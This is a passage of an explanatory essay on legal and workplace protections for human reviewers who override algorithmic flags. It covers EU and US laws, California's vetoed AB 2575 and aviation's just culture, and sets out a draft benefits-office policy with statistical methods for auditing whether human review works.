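The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, regulates companies such as food-delivery apps, whose software assigns work, sets pay and suspends accounts. If the software flags a courier for faking deliveries and proposes suspending him, Article 10(5) requires a human to make the decision. Article 10(2) requires the company to have enough people overseeing such decisions, with the competence, training and authority to override the software. It also protects these people from "dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment" when they exercise their functions.

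This protection applies whether or not the override was correct, and it applies equally to an overseer who agrees with the software. "Other adverse treatment" could include worse shifts or a blocked promotion, but courts will have to decide its scope.

Article 10 has a much narrower scope, covering only digital labour platforms. Article 2 defines such a platform as one that provides a service at least partly online and at a customer's request, organises paid work by individuals to provide it, and uses automated monitoring or decision-making. An office that pays rent support doesn't organise anyone's work for a customer, so Article 10 doesn't protect its reviewers, however closely their job resembles the overseer's. Even inside a platform company, the article concerns decisions about the people who do the work, so it probably doesn't cover someone who checks flags on customers' payments.

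An overseer may also find the protection hard to enforce. Under Article 23, if a courier shows facts suggesting that the platform dismissed him for using his rights, the platform must prove that it had another reason. But that rule and the right to redress in Article 18 cover only "persons performing platform work". An overseer on the office staff is not one, so her remedy depends on national law. Data-protection authorities enforce Articles 7 to 11 "as far as data-protection matters are concerned", with fines up to the GDPR's highest limit, but it is unclear whether sacking an overseer is a data-protection matter.

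Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. Under EU case law, a directive does not by itself impose duties on a private company. In a state that missed the deadline, an overseer therefore generally can't rely on Article 10(2) against a private employer, so she needs to check what her country has enacted.

### The Right to Override Act

The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025) is far more detailed. Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced it on 9 October 2025, and the Senate referred it to its health and labor committee. The bill lapses unless Congress passes it before its current term ends in January 2027.

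It would cover licensed, registered and certified health professionals, including home health aides and doctors who have only admitting privileges at a hospital. It would also cover insurers' employees who decide whether a plan will pay for treatment. The alleged targets at naviHealth for agreeing with the model applied to employees of an insurer's subsidiary, and a law that covered only staff who treat patients would not have protected those employees.

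The bill would protect a professional who overrides an output if she judges, at the time, that the override is appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law, even if her judgment turns out to be wrong. It would not protect her if her employer punished her for following a wrong output.

The list of adverse employment actions has eleven items:

- firing, suspension or demotion
- discipline or a retaliatory investigation
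- a more burdensome work schedule
- a missed promotion
- denial of pay, a pay rise or benefits such as training, travel and telework
- loss of admitting privileges
- duties that don't fit the person's job, skills or experience
- losing the ability to practise at a particular location
- a bad performance review
- any other change in working conditions that a reasonable person would see as materially adverse
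- any other action or inaction that leaves the person materially worse off

Protections against milder forms of retaliation may matter most, because a manager who dislikes overrides is unlikely to fire a nurse over one but can easily write in her annual review that she needs to work better with the software.

The bill also restricts "override data", meaning any data on how far people follow or depart from the AI's outputs. Employers would need a policy that prohibits sharing such data about a named professional or a group so small that its members could be identified. There are exceptions for telling patients about decisions in their care and for legal proceedings, and employers could still review how well the AI performs. Without individual figures, a manager can't enforce an agreement target or spot a reviewer who overrides everything without reading it. The bill does not define "sharing",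 so it is unclear whether a supervisor could look up her own team's figures.

Each employer would need a committee on its AI systems. The committee would have at least as many non-managers as managers and would include members from any union that represents the staff. It would advise on policy, meet at least quarterly and report its findings. The employer would have to review the findings but would not be required to follow them.

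The Department of Health and Human Services would enforce the duties on policy, training and committees. The Department of Labor would handle retaliation, with penalties of up to $76,987 per violation and ten times that for repeat violations. A worker could also sue for her losses, or up to three times that amount. Courts could add $5,000 to $20,000 for each adverse action, and $10,000 to $100,000 for retaliation against someone who complained or testified. They could also order the employer to take her back while the case was pending. An arbitration clause signed before the dispute would not prevent her from suing.

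For complaints to the Department of Labor, the bill borrows its burden of proof from a US law that protects aviation whistleblowers. Under that law, the worker has to show that the protected act contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. This demanding standard addresses the common case in which a manager has several reasons for punishing a worker but admits only to an acceptable one.

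The protection stops at the workplace. Section 303 leaves a professional fully exposed to a malpractice claim over treatment she gave after an override.

### California's AB 2575

California came closest to enacting a protection of this kind for health workers. The legislature passed AB 2575 on 31 August 2026, with a final Assembly vote of 51 to 16, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September.

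In April, amendments set out in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026) narrowed the bill. They limited the ban to retaliation "based solely on" a worker's override of an output or reliance on it, and removed a ban on technology that replaces or limits professional judgement.

The final text of AB 2575 covered workers who provide direct patient care, so it would not have protected an insurer's coverage staff. It did not list the forms that retaliation can take. A worker could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner, who could have investigated, ordered temporary relief, issued a citation or sued the employer. Workers would still have had to meet the standard of care and follow their employer's written procedures, except for any procedure that required them to accept an output or not to override it. Without that exception, a hospital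 could have written a rule against overrides and punished workers who broke it.

In patients' lawsuits, the bill would also have stopped a company that built or deployed a clinical tool from escaping liability by arguing that a nurse's failure to override the tool was a superseding cause, meaning a later event that breaks the legal link between a defendant's conduct and the harm. The company could still have argued that the nurse shared the fault.

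The California Nurses Association and the state's labor federation sponsored the bill. National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* describes nurses as the last line of defence for patients and says they catch errors every day and need to override unsafe outputs without fear. Liz Ortega, the bill's author, also made her point about the double bind to the committee, and added that employers press staff to defer to systems that may be opaque or biased. These statements give the case for the bill but no data on how often employers punish overrides.

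A coalition of hospitals, doctors' associations, insurers and technology groups opposed AB 2575. The California Hospital Association's letter of 18 August, *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), argued that the bill would let a worker override an output "without review or supervision" and expose hospitals to liability for correcting a clinician's mistake through peer review or discipline. The letter also objected to disclosure rules, which the final bill did not contain. After the veto, the association's *Bill Tracker* described the bill as prohibiting adverse action "even when a patient is harmed".

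The hospitals overstated their case. The final text let the Labor Commissioner consider other reasons for the employer's action, including a failure to meet the standard of care, so a hospital could still have disciplined a nurse for bad care. But they had identified a real difficulty. If a nurse overrides a sepsis alert and the patient turns out to have sepsis, the override and the alleged bad care are the same act, so someone has to decide whether the hospital punished the nurse for the override or for the care.

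Newsom objected that the "solely based on" standard was impractical and that the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026). The bill did not require the Commissioner to reach a final view on whether a worker had met her clinical duties, but it would be hard to tell whether a hospital's stated reason was a pretext without forming some opinion of how serious the error was. The word "solely", added in the April amendments, could also have hurt workers, because an employer that found any second reason, such as lateness, might have avoided liability.

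Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) points out that Newsom's message did not discuss the provision on lawsuits, so his reasons for rejecting that provision are unknown. According to Holland & Knight, he commended the bill's aims and urged the legislature to return to the subject. He also signed AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed staff exercise independent judgement when AI informs care. In Nonalgorithmic's summary, California strengthened the requirement for professional judgement without adopting the proposed protections for disagreeing with an algorithm.

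Another new law, SB 947, may help some workers indirectly. From July 2027, California employers can't discipline or dismiss someone based on software output alone, and a person must corroborate it with other evidence. If a hospital's software scored nurses by how often they followed its advice, the hospital presumably couldn't punish a nurse for a low score alone. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that unions got seven of the nine AI bills they had asked for. The two that failed would have protected health workers.

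| | Platform Work Directive | Right to Override Act | AB 2575 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force, with national laws due by 2 December 2026 | Introduced in October 2025 and sent to committee | Passed in August 2026, vetoed in September |
| Who is covered | People who oversee automated decisions about platform workers | Health professionals and insurers' coverage staff | Workers who provide direct patient care |
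| Protected acts | Carrying out the oversight, including overrides | Overriding an output, or complaining about violations | Overriding an output or relying on it |
| What counts as punishment | Dismissal, discipline and "other adverse treatment" | Eleven listed kinds, including bad reviews | Retaliation or discrimination "based solely on" the decision |
| Who enforces | National authorities and courts | Two federal departments, state authorities and workers who sue | The state Labor Commissioner |

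### Whether the AI Act protects the overseer's job

The oversight rules in the EU's AI Act require that reviewers be given authority, but don't stop an employer from punishing them for using it. Article 87 comes closest to such a protection, by applying the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report infringements of the Act. A reviewer might be able to rely on it if she reported that her office had denied overseers any real authority. But a reviewer who only dismisses a flag isn't reporting an infringement, so Article 87 doesn't cover her.

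General employment law or civil-service rules may give the reviewer some protection. These usually require her employer to have a fair reason for firing her, but an office could argue that letting a fraud through is a fair reason. She needs a rule that covers that situation directly.

### Just culture in aviation

Aviation has had to draw a similar boundary. Airlines and regulators need pilots, controllers and mechanics to report their own mistakes, because others can't learn from a near miss that goes unreported. People stop reporting if every report leads to punishment, but a promise never to punish anyone would protect a pilot who flew drunk.

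The compromise is called "just culture". Regulation (EU) No 376/2014, the EU's law on reporting aviation incidents, defines it as a culture in which front-line staff are not punished for acts and decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated. An older scheme in the United States has a similar boundary. NASA has collected confidential safety reports since 1976, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

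A just culture requires judging a decision separately from its result, which people find difficult. In experiments the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, participants who knew how an event had turned out rated that outcome as more predictable than those who did not. A manager who has just learned that a claim was fraudulent will probably overestimate how obvious the warning signs in the file were.

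The psychologist James Reason popularised a substitution test, in which the assessor asks whether someone else with the same training, in the same circumstances, might well have done the same thing. If so, punishing the person being assessed will not prevent the next error.

The aviation model doesn't transfer perfectly, because its strongest protections apply to people who report an error, whereas a benefits reviewer mainly needs protection for a decision. The office also can't rely on her to report her mistakes, because a claim leaves the queue once she dismisses its flag, and she may never learn that she was wrong. The term "gross negligence" is also open to interpretation. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, has argued that who draws the line matters more than where they draw it. If the manager who wants to punish the reviewer also decides whether she was grossly careless, the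 policy gives her little protection.

### Recording a decision not to act

Judging a dismissal fairly requires a record of what the reviewer knew when she made it. But if dismissing a flag takes more paperwork than confirming it, the reviewer has a reason to confirm. US banks have faced the same problem with suspicious activity reports, which they file with the government when a customer may be laundering money. Software flags transactions, and an analyst decides whether to report them.

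Federal regulators had long encouraged banks to document decisions not to file suspicious activity reports. In October 2025, FinCEN (the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau) and four banking regulators stated in *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* that the law does not require this documentation, and that a short statement will usually be enough if a bank chooses to write one. The guidance made these decisions easier to document but did not change the underlying law.

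Even with the guidance, reporting a suspicion is legally safer than dismissing it. Federal law shields banks and their staff from civil liability for reporting a suspicion, but has no matching shield for a bank that missed a launderer because an analyst decided not to report. The guidance might even leave a cautious analyst worse off, because if her bank keeps no record of her reasons, she can't show later that they were good.

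The benefits office should copy the short statement but make it mandatory. Two or three sentences are enough, provided that reviewers must write as much when they confirm a flag. A note like the training course's sample dismissal would take about two minutes to write and could save the reviewer months of trouble.

### A policy for the benefits office

The following draft takes its equal treatment of both decisions from AB 2575 and the Directive, its broad idea of punishment from the Senate bill, and its boundary for misconduct from aviation. Nobody has tested the combination, and a lawyer would need to fit it to local employment law.

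> 1. This policy covers everyone who checks flags for the office, including temporary and agency staff. It protects decisions to confirm and to dismiss equally.
> 2. Every decision needs a short written reason that names the evidence. Neither decision needs a longer reason than the other, and a dismissal does not need a supervisor's signature.
> 3. Nobody may set a target for how often reviewers agree with the tool, or use a reviewer's agreement rate to decide her appraisal, shifts, pay, promotion or contract renewal. Figures on individual reviewers go only to an auditor outside their line of management.
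> 4. Anyone who assesses a decision must judge it on the file, guidance and time the reviewer had when she made it, and may not treat a bad outcome as proof of a bad decision.
> 5. The office takes responsibility for errors reviewers make in good faith. It corrects them, compensates anyone harmed and answers any complaint or claim. It does not discipline the reviewer, disadvantage her in any other way or name her publicly as the cause.
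> 6. Rule 5 does not protect bad faith, gross carelessness or discrimination. Bad faith means deciding for a reason unrelated to the evidence, such as a bribe, a friendship or a grudge. Gross carelessness means ignoring a risk that would have been obvious to any reviewer with the same training and workload. Discrimination means treating a claimant differently because of a characteristic such as ethnicity, sex or disability, either knowingly or after a warning.
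> 7. The office may assess a reviewer's accuracy over many decisions against independently checked answers, counting both kinds of error. If her accuracy is poor, the office offers training first and then other work at the same pay.
> 8. The office must prove that an exception in rule 6 applies. A panel with equal numbers of managers and reviewers decides. No member may manage the reviewer or have worked on the claim, and a tie counts in her favour.
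> 9. Anyone may report a suspected fault in the tool to a named official outside the fraud team. The official replies within five working days and can suspend the affected type of flag. Rule 5 protects an honest report even if the tool proves to be working correctly.
> 10. A reviewer who believes the office has broken this policy may ask the panel to reverse the action and restore any lost pay. She keeps her right to go to a union, a regulator or a court.

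Rule 1 has to cover confirmations as well as dismissals, because protecting only dismissals would bias reviewers toward dismissing flags. If the policy removed all blame for a wrongful dismissal but left any for a wrongful confirmation, a reviewer's blame threshold would rise to 100%, and her safest choice would be to dismiss every flag. When the policy removes blame for both errors, she has little personal stake in either answer and can apply the office's own standard.

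The office needs records of dismissals to test the tool and the review, but the person who writes appraisals doesn't need each reviewer's agreement rate. The Senate bill leaves this problem unresolved. Rule 3 resolves it with an auditor, who can look for unusual patterns and send only the suspicious ones to the panel.

Rule 5 matters because even a good team will make errors. The good reviewers described earlier would make 575 errors in 5,750 decisions, or about 144 each in a team of four, so an office that punished every error would soon lose all its reviewers.

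The rule also stops the office from using the reviewer as an excuse. If the tool has a known fault and the reviewer misses a wrong flag, the claimant should get a remedy from the office that bought the tool. AB 2575 would have set a similar limit on defendants in court. A workplace policy can't bind a court or take away a claimant's right to sue, but it can commit the office not to blame its own employee.

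A useful report under rule 9 is specific. If a reviewer writes "The tool keeps flagging people whose children have left for university", the official can check that against recent dismissals. If the fault is real, suspending that type of flag saves other reviewers from overriding it one claim at a time. The reporter should hear what the official found, since people are unlikely to keep reporting faults if nothing seems to happen.

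An employer can often change a policy on its own, and may be most tempted to do so after an embarrassing fraud, so the staff's union or works council should try to get the rules into a collective agreement. The U.S. Senate bill would leave such agreements in place, and the European Union directive lets member states encourage agreements that are more favourable to platform workers.

### The objection that protection shelters bad reviewers

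The hospitals' main objection applies to benefits offices too. A reviewer who knows she won't be punished for errors might stop reading files properly, or dismiss flags because she dislikes the software or sympathises with everyone who needs help with rent. She might also be lenient only towards people like herself. The panel includes her colleagues, who may be reluctant to find against her, and rule 8 puts the burden of proof on the office. This policy will certainly let some careless reviewers keep jobs they would otherwise have lost.

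Punishing people for individual misses is a poor way to find careless reviewers. About 1.8% of the claims that a good reviewer dismisses are fraudulent. For someone who dismisses 95% of flags unread, the share is 13.9%, the same as in the whole queue. If the office fully investigated 100 dismissals by each of them, it would find about two frauds for the good reviewer and about 14 for the careless one, so an auditor could usually tell them apart. But the good reviewer's sample would include at least one fraud about five times in six, so a manager who reacts to one missed fraud will mostly be punishing bad luck.

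The policy also produces the records the office needs to enforce its limits. Written reasons, provisional judgements and access times make it much harder to hide a habit of closing files unread. In an office where only dismissals need reasons, a careless reviewer can avoid notice by confirming every flag, because no missed fraud will be attributed to her. This carelessness harms honest claimants, and a system that punishes only missed frauds doesn't detect it.

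Prejudice is harder to detect because one biased decision can look like a reasonable one. A reviewer may accept a landlord's word when the claimant has a familiar surname, ask for more proof when the surname is foreign, and give reasons that sound sensible in both files. The auditor has to compare similar claims from different groups, and may need hundreds of decisions to distinguish a real difference from chance. This is why rule 6 covers differential treatment that continues after a warning. A reviewer who did not realise she was biased should first see the comparison and get some training, but the claimants she harmed need a remedy immediately, whatever she intended.

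The objection is strongest for reviewers who are somewhat worse than their colleagues but not grossly careless. Rule 5 prevents the office from disciplining them for particular errors, so rule 7 is its only way to deal with them. Rule 7 lets managers move a reviewer to other work because of her measured accuracy, but not merely because she disagrees with the tool. This only works if the office pays for independent checks. There is little direct evidence on how written protection changes reviewers' behaviour, so the office should watch for a fall in accuracy after it introduces the policy.

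### One disputed dismissal

Suppose the tool flags a man in May because he says he lives alone but the address register lists a second adult. His score is in the lower band. The reviewer finds a tenancy agreement that names only him. She then phones the landlord, who says the previous tenant left in February. She dismisses the flag and records both facts.

In November, after a tip-off, the fraud team finds that the man's partner has lived with him all along and that the landlord is her brother. The office has overpaid €3,000. The reviewer's team leader proposes a written warning, pointing out that the bank statements in the file showed three payments from the partner and that the reviewer's note does not mention them.

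The panel starts with what she knew in May. It leaves out that the landlord was a relative, because nothing in the file showed this, but it has to count the payments, which were in the file. In the lower band, the odds of fraud are 200 to 3,960, a probability of 4.8%. A tenancy agreement that names only the claimant multiplies the odds by 0.53, which lowers the probability to 2.6%. The panel gives the landlord's call no weight because he also signed the agreement, so he is not a separate source.

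A friend repaying a loan could explain the payments, but if they are three times as common in fraudulent claims as in honest ones, the odds of fraud rise to about 316 to 3,960. That is a probability of 7.4%, below the office's 33% threshold for opening an inquiry. Dismissing the flag would therefore have been correct under the office's standard even if the reviewer had noticed the payments.

The panel then applies the substitution test by giving the May file, without the outcome, to three reviewers from another team. Two dismiss the flag, and one asks for more evidence. The access log shows that the original reviewer spent 22 minutes on the file on a day when she had 16 claims. Missing the payments was an ordinary oversight, and the panel rejects the warning.

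The team leader was right that the reviewer had missed something. The office tells the reviewer about the payments but doesn't put a note on her personnel record. It adds "check whether the landlord is related to the claimant" to the guidance for everyone. An authorised official reaches a finding on the new evidence and decides how much the man must repay. If an auditor asks why the office lost €3,000, the office takes responsibility.

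The same dismissal could lead to a different result if the facts changed:

| Change to the facts | Result under the policy |
|---|---|
| The reviewer pasted the same reason into 60 claims and closed each file within a minute | Gross carelessness, unless the office gave her no time to do anything else |
| The partner was her friend, and she dismissed the flag to help her | Bad faith |
| She knowingly opened inquiries on the same evidence when claimants had foreign surnames | Discrimination |
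| Her manager had assigned her 40 claims that day, and she missed the payments in the rush | No action against her, and the office reviews the workload |
| She confirmed the flag, and the man turned out to be honest | The same protection for her, and an apology and any compensation due from the office |

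## Testing whether the human check works, and when to stop relying on it

Under the draft policy, the office can't punish a reviewer for a single missed fraud, so it needs another way to notice when reviews are going wrong. The software already records the share of flags that reviewers dismiss, but that figure doesn't show whether they dismiss the right ones.

### What a dismissal rate can reveal

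The office can interpret the dismissal rate only if an audit has measured the tool's precision independently of what reviewers confirm. In the running example, a perfect reviewer would dismiss 86% of flags. If a team dismisses only 9%, it is confirming at least 77 false flags in every 100 it receives. A very low rate can therefore show that the check has failed, but a rate near 86% can't show that it works, because a team could reach that rate without opening a file.

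Splitting the dismissal rate by score band makes the test harder to pass by accident. A perfect reviewer would dismiss 95% of the flags in the lower band and 62% in the upper one. A team that dismissed 79% of each would dismiss 1,256 of the 1,590 upper-band flags. Only 990 of the 1,590 are false, so the team would have dismissed at least 266 real frauds.

### Seeded cases and how many the office needs

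Seeded cases let the office compare reviewers' decisions with known right answers. Old claims that an official has fully investigated are a good source, once the office has changed the names, dates and addresses. The file must contain the evidence that settles the case, including a note of what the landlord said, because the reviewer can't phone the landlord of an invented claimant. As soon as she decides, the software should show her the right answer and withdraw the case so that nobody acts on it. Staff should know that the office seeds the queue, but not which claims are seeded.

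The office needs both seeded false flags and seeded true ones. With only false flags, someone who dismissed everything would get full marks.

Suppose a team dismisses 40 of 50 seeded false flags. Its rate is 80%, but a different 50 cases would probably have given a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the true rate. With *p* for the observed share, *n* for the number of cases and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs from the lower to the upper value of

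[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| Seeded false flags | Dismissed | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, by one reviewer | 4 | 80% | 38% to 96% |
| 50, by the team | 40 | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| 200, by the team | 160 | 80% | 74% to 85% |

The first interval is too wide to use in an appraisal because it includes both worse-than-chance and nearly perfect performance. A margin of five percentage points either way requires about 250 cases.

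Adding 200 false and 100 true flags to the year's queue would take 125 hours at 25 minutes each, about 5% more than the office already spends. The additions would barely change the share of fraud in the queue (from 13.9% to 14.9%), so reviewers would have no reason to change their expectations. The intervals account only for chance. If the seeded files are tidier than real ones, the test will overstate how well reviewers do, however many files the office uses.

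### Planted weapons in airport scanners

Airports have used seeded cases for more than two decades. In June 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported that the US aviation regulator was introducing threat image projection, which inserts fictional images of guns and other items into the X-ray pictures that screeners inspect and records whether they spot each one. Schwaninger and Wales quote a 1964 discussion of the same idea for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

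Real weapons are so rare that screeners rarely learn whether they would catch one, and they become more willing to pass a bag as clear. Planted images make threats more common and give screeners immediate feedback. They also reveal changes in performance that real threats are too rare to show. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study of checkpoint data in which screeners caught 2% fewer planted items after ten minutes of heavy work, and the decline sped up as the shift went on. The EU lets screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over time.

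Scoring individual screeners is harder. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* strongly recommends pooling results until the sample is large enough. It also recommends using a large, representative library of threat images and accounting for each item's difficulty and angle, what overlaps it, and how cluttered the bag is. In a benefits office, the equivalent factors would be the length of the file and how clearly the evidence settles the case.

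The precedent has limits. A screener sees far more bags in a day than a reviewer sees claims, so useful samples build up much sooner in screening. Planted weapons test whether screeners miss threats, but the benefits office's more common error is confirming a false flag. The findings also show only that planted images can measure performance, not that they help screeners catch more real weapons.

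### Separating skill from readiness to dismiss

Signal detection theory, which separated the effects of the labels in the face-matching experiment, can also separate a reviewer's skill (*d′*) from how much evidence she wants before she confirms a flag (*c*). *H* is now the share of true flags that she confirms, and *F* is the share of false flags that she confirms.

| Reviewer | True flags confirmed | False flags confirmed | *d′* | *c* | Flags dismissed |
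|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 | 79% |
| Compliant | 98% | 90% | 0.77 | −1.67 | 9% |
| Compliant, after an order to dismiss more | 43% | 17% | 0.77 | 0.55 | 79% |
| Dismisses 79% at random | 21% | 21% | 0 | 0.81 | 79% |

The third row assumes that the order changes the compliant reviewer's criterion but not her skill. Her dismissal rate now matches the good reviewer's, yet she confirms 347 frauds and about 860 honest claims, while the good reviewer confirms 720 frauds and 495 honest claims. A manager who saw only the dismissal rate would think the order had solved the problem. To raise her skill (*d′*), the office has to give her better evidence, more time or useful practice.

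According to *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), accuracy and agreement rates can hide the same problem. When AI support tested hypotheses instead of recommending an answer, people's evidence threshold stayed about where it was without AI.

If the team that dismissed 40 of 50 seeded false flags also confirmed 45 of 50 true ones, its *d′* would be 2.12, with a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 2.7, which is clearly better than the compliant reviewer's. A single reviewer who confirmed all five of her seeded true flags would have no calculable *d′*, because *z*(100%) is infinite.

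The office can also work out what the criterion should be. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that a person should use one criterion when the system has raised an alert and another when it hasn't. Every claim in the review queue comes with an alert, and there are 6.2 false flags for each true one. If a missed fraud is twice as bad as a wrongful confirmation, a reviewer should confirm only when the evidence in the file is at least 3.1 times (6.2 / 2) as typical of fraudulent claims as of honest ones. For someone with the good reviewer's skill, this means a *c* of 0.44. By the office's own standard, then, even the good reviewer confirms a little too readily. With a *c* of 0.44, she would miss 160 frauds instead of 80, but wrongly confirm about 210 claims instead of 495.

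A low *d′* can have several causes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats oversight as a search for cues, which can fail because of poor attention, motivation or training. The cue may also be missing from the file. The office can check for this by giving the same seeded cases to an experienced investigator with no time limit. If she can't tell the true flags from the false ones either, the reviewers need better files.

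### Blind re-review of confirmed and dismissed flags

Seeded cases test reviewers on examples the office chose. To learn how reviewers do on real claims, the office should mix random samples of confirmed and dismissed flags and give them to a second reviewer who can't see the first decision.

When a second reviewer disagrees with a dismissal, either reviewer may be wrong. Suppose the sample includes 200 claims whose flags a good reviewer dismissed, and three or four of those claims are fraudulent. An equally good second reviewer would confirm the flags on about 23 of the 200, and about 20 of those 23 claims would be honest. If the office counted every disagreement as a missed fraud, it would overstate the misses about sixfold. The office should fully investigate the disagreements, along with some cases where the reviewers agree, since both may have made the same mistake.

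Suppose the investigations find that 4 of the 200 dismissals and 118 of 200 confirmations are fraudulent. The office must scale each result to its own group:

| | Flags | Fraudulent in sample | Estimated frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 1,215 | 118 of 200 (59%) | 717 |
| Dismissed | 4,535 | 4 of 200 (2%) | 91 |

The team therefore kept about 89% of the frauds it saw (717 / 808). Without scaling, the office would calculate 118 / 122, or 97%, which is too high because it sampled a much smaller share of the dismissals. The 2% has a 95% interval of 0.8% to 5%, so the team may have dismissed between 35 and 228 frauds. Even 5% is well below the 13.9% expected if the team were dismissing flags unread.

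### A random sample of unflagged claims

None of these tests covers the 94,250 claims that the tool let through. In the example, 200 of them are fraudulent, or one in 471. A random sample of 1,000 would take 333 hours to read at 20 minutes a claim, and would probably contain about two frauds. If it contained exactly two, the 95% interval for the total number of missed frauds would be 52 to 684.

This sample is an inefficient way to get an exact count, but it could reveal a serious failure, such as a whole type of fraud that the tool never flags. It is also the only part of the audit that doesn't depend on the tool's flags. Nobody has reason to suspect the people in the sample, so the office should start with records it already holds and contact a claimant only if those records conflict.

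### Review times and errors by group

Access logs show how long each file was open. A reviewer who closes a 30-page file after 40 seconds can't have read it, but a slow review isn't necessarily careful. The logs are more useful when combined with seeded cases. If the team dismisses 80% of seeded false flags in the morning and 70% in the afternoon, tiredness is a likely cause. Reliably detecting that gap would take about 290 seeded false flags in each half of the day, so the office may need to pool two or three years of results.

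The office should also compare how often reviewers confirm flags on honest claimants in each group. Comparing overall confirmation rates isn't enough, because a larger share of one group's flags may be real fraud. To detect the gap in the earlier example, where reviewers dismissed 95% of false flags on the majority and 85% on the minority, the office would need about 140 seeded false flags for each group. It can use the same files with different surnames, as long as no reviewer sees both versions.

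Even impartial reviewers can preserve a bias in the tool. If the tool wrongly flags 4% of honest claimants in one group and 8% in another, and reviewers dismiss 90% of the false flags in both, then 0.4% of honest claimants in the first group and 0.8% in the second face a needless inquiry. Review lowers both rates, but the second is still twice the first.

### Keeping the results out of appraisals

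Managers need the team's results to decide on workload, training and the tool's future. They don't need to know who missed which seeded case, and individual scores would mislead them. Suppose four reviewers each dismiss 80% of false flags in the long run. If each gets five seeded false flags, there is a 70% chance that at least one reviewer will dismiss three or fewer, so a manager who spoke to the lowest scorer would usually be reacting to luck.

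The office can keep the measurement and still follow rule 3 of its policy. The software stores seeded results under a code, and only the outside auditor holds the key. Each reviewer sees her own answers immediately, as feedback. Managers get one figure for the whole team each quarter, and no breakdown that covers fewer than 50 cases or fewer than three reviewers. They also shouldn't get overlapping totals, because if one reviewer is on leave in March, comparing March with April would reveal much of her result. The US Senate bill's limits on sharing override data have a similar purpose.

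Rule 7 lets the office act on a reviewer's accuracy over many decisions. At one seeded false flag a day, collecting the 250 needed for a five-point margin of error would take more than a year. The auditor can start sooner if the gap between the reviewer's accuracy and her colleagues' is very large, but should first check that she had the same kind of files and the same amount of time as they did.

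### What public bodies disclose

Very few public bodies publish enough for an outsider to repeat any of these tests. Das and colleagues found Canada's register "nearly silent" on how border officers review the flags from a tool that looks for high-risk travellers and goods. The tool draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other tool in the register, yet a reader can't tell whether its flags are advice or trigger a mandatory check. Das and colleagues also cite a separate count that found published government assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools in Canada.

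Dedyaev compared six US state and county welfare systems and found published override rates for only one, the Allegheny child-welfare tool. New York's labor department publicised a figure of more than $36 billion in "prevented fraud", but when the State Comptroller's auditors asked for evidence, the department couldn't document the number and refused to give them the data they needed to assess it independently.

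More detailed registers also leave out a lot. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines a Dutch city's register entry for a tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare. The entry covers the data, the caseworkers' discretion and the complaints procedure. When eight people from the city, the ombudsmen's offices and civil society groups mapped how the system works, they identified hazards that the register alone didn't show, including deteriorating performance and claimants' inability to contest wrong decisions.

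A published override rate would be a start, but it has the same weakness as one kept inside the office. A useful entry would also give the audited precision, the results for seeded true and false flags, and the sample sizes.

### Green's case against human oversight policies

This testing assumes that a human check is worth having if it works. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that governments have mostly not asked whether it does. Of the 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents he surveyed, 20 restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

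He finds all three approaches inadequate. An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Discretion doesn't reliably help, because people tend to override good advice and accept bad advice. Policies that require meaningful oversight don't define it, and the measures they call for, such as explanations or a warning against over-reliance, have mostly failed in experiments. Agencies also rely on their staff to catch the mistakes of a tool they bought because it predicts better than those staff.

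Green also argues that ineffective oversight does harm by making flawed tools look safe. Some regulators treat frequent overrides as a sign that human reviewers have a real role. Green replies that if a tool needs that many corrections, the agency should improve it or stop using it. This applies to the benefits office, whose reviewers ought to override six of every seven flags.

Human oversight can also shift blame onto the operator. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, except that the operator absorbs blame and protects the technology instead of the driver. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full.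 Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filters. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but she argues that they took the blame for a failure over which they had limited control. Her cases show how this can happen but don't measure its frequency.

Green describes a similar reaction after Detroit police wrongly arrested a man over a false face match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time.

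### Whether people and AI do better together

Experiments partly support Green's first charge. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in units of standard deviation, using Hedges' *g*.

| Comparison | Average difference (95% interval) |
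|---|---|
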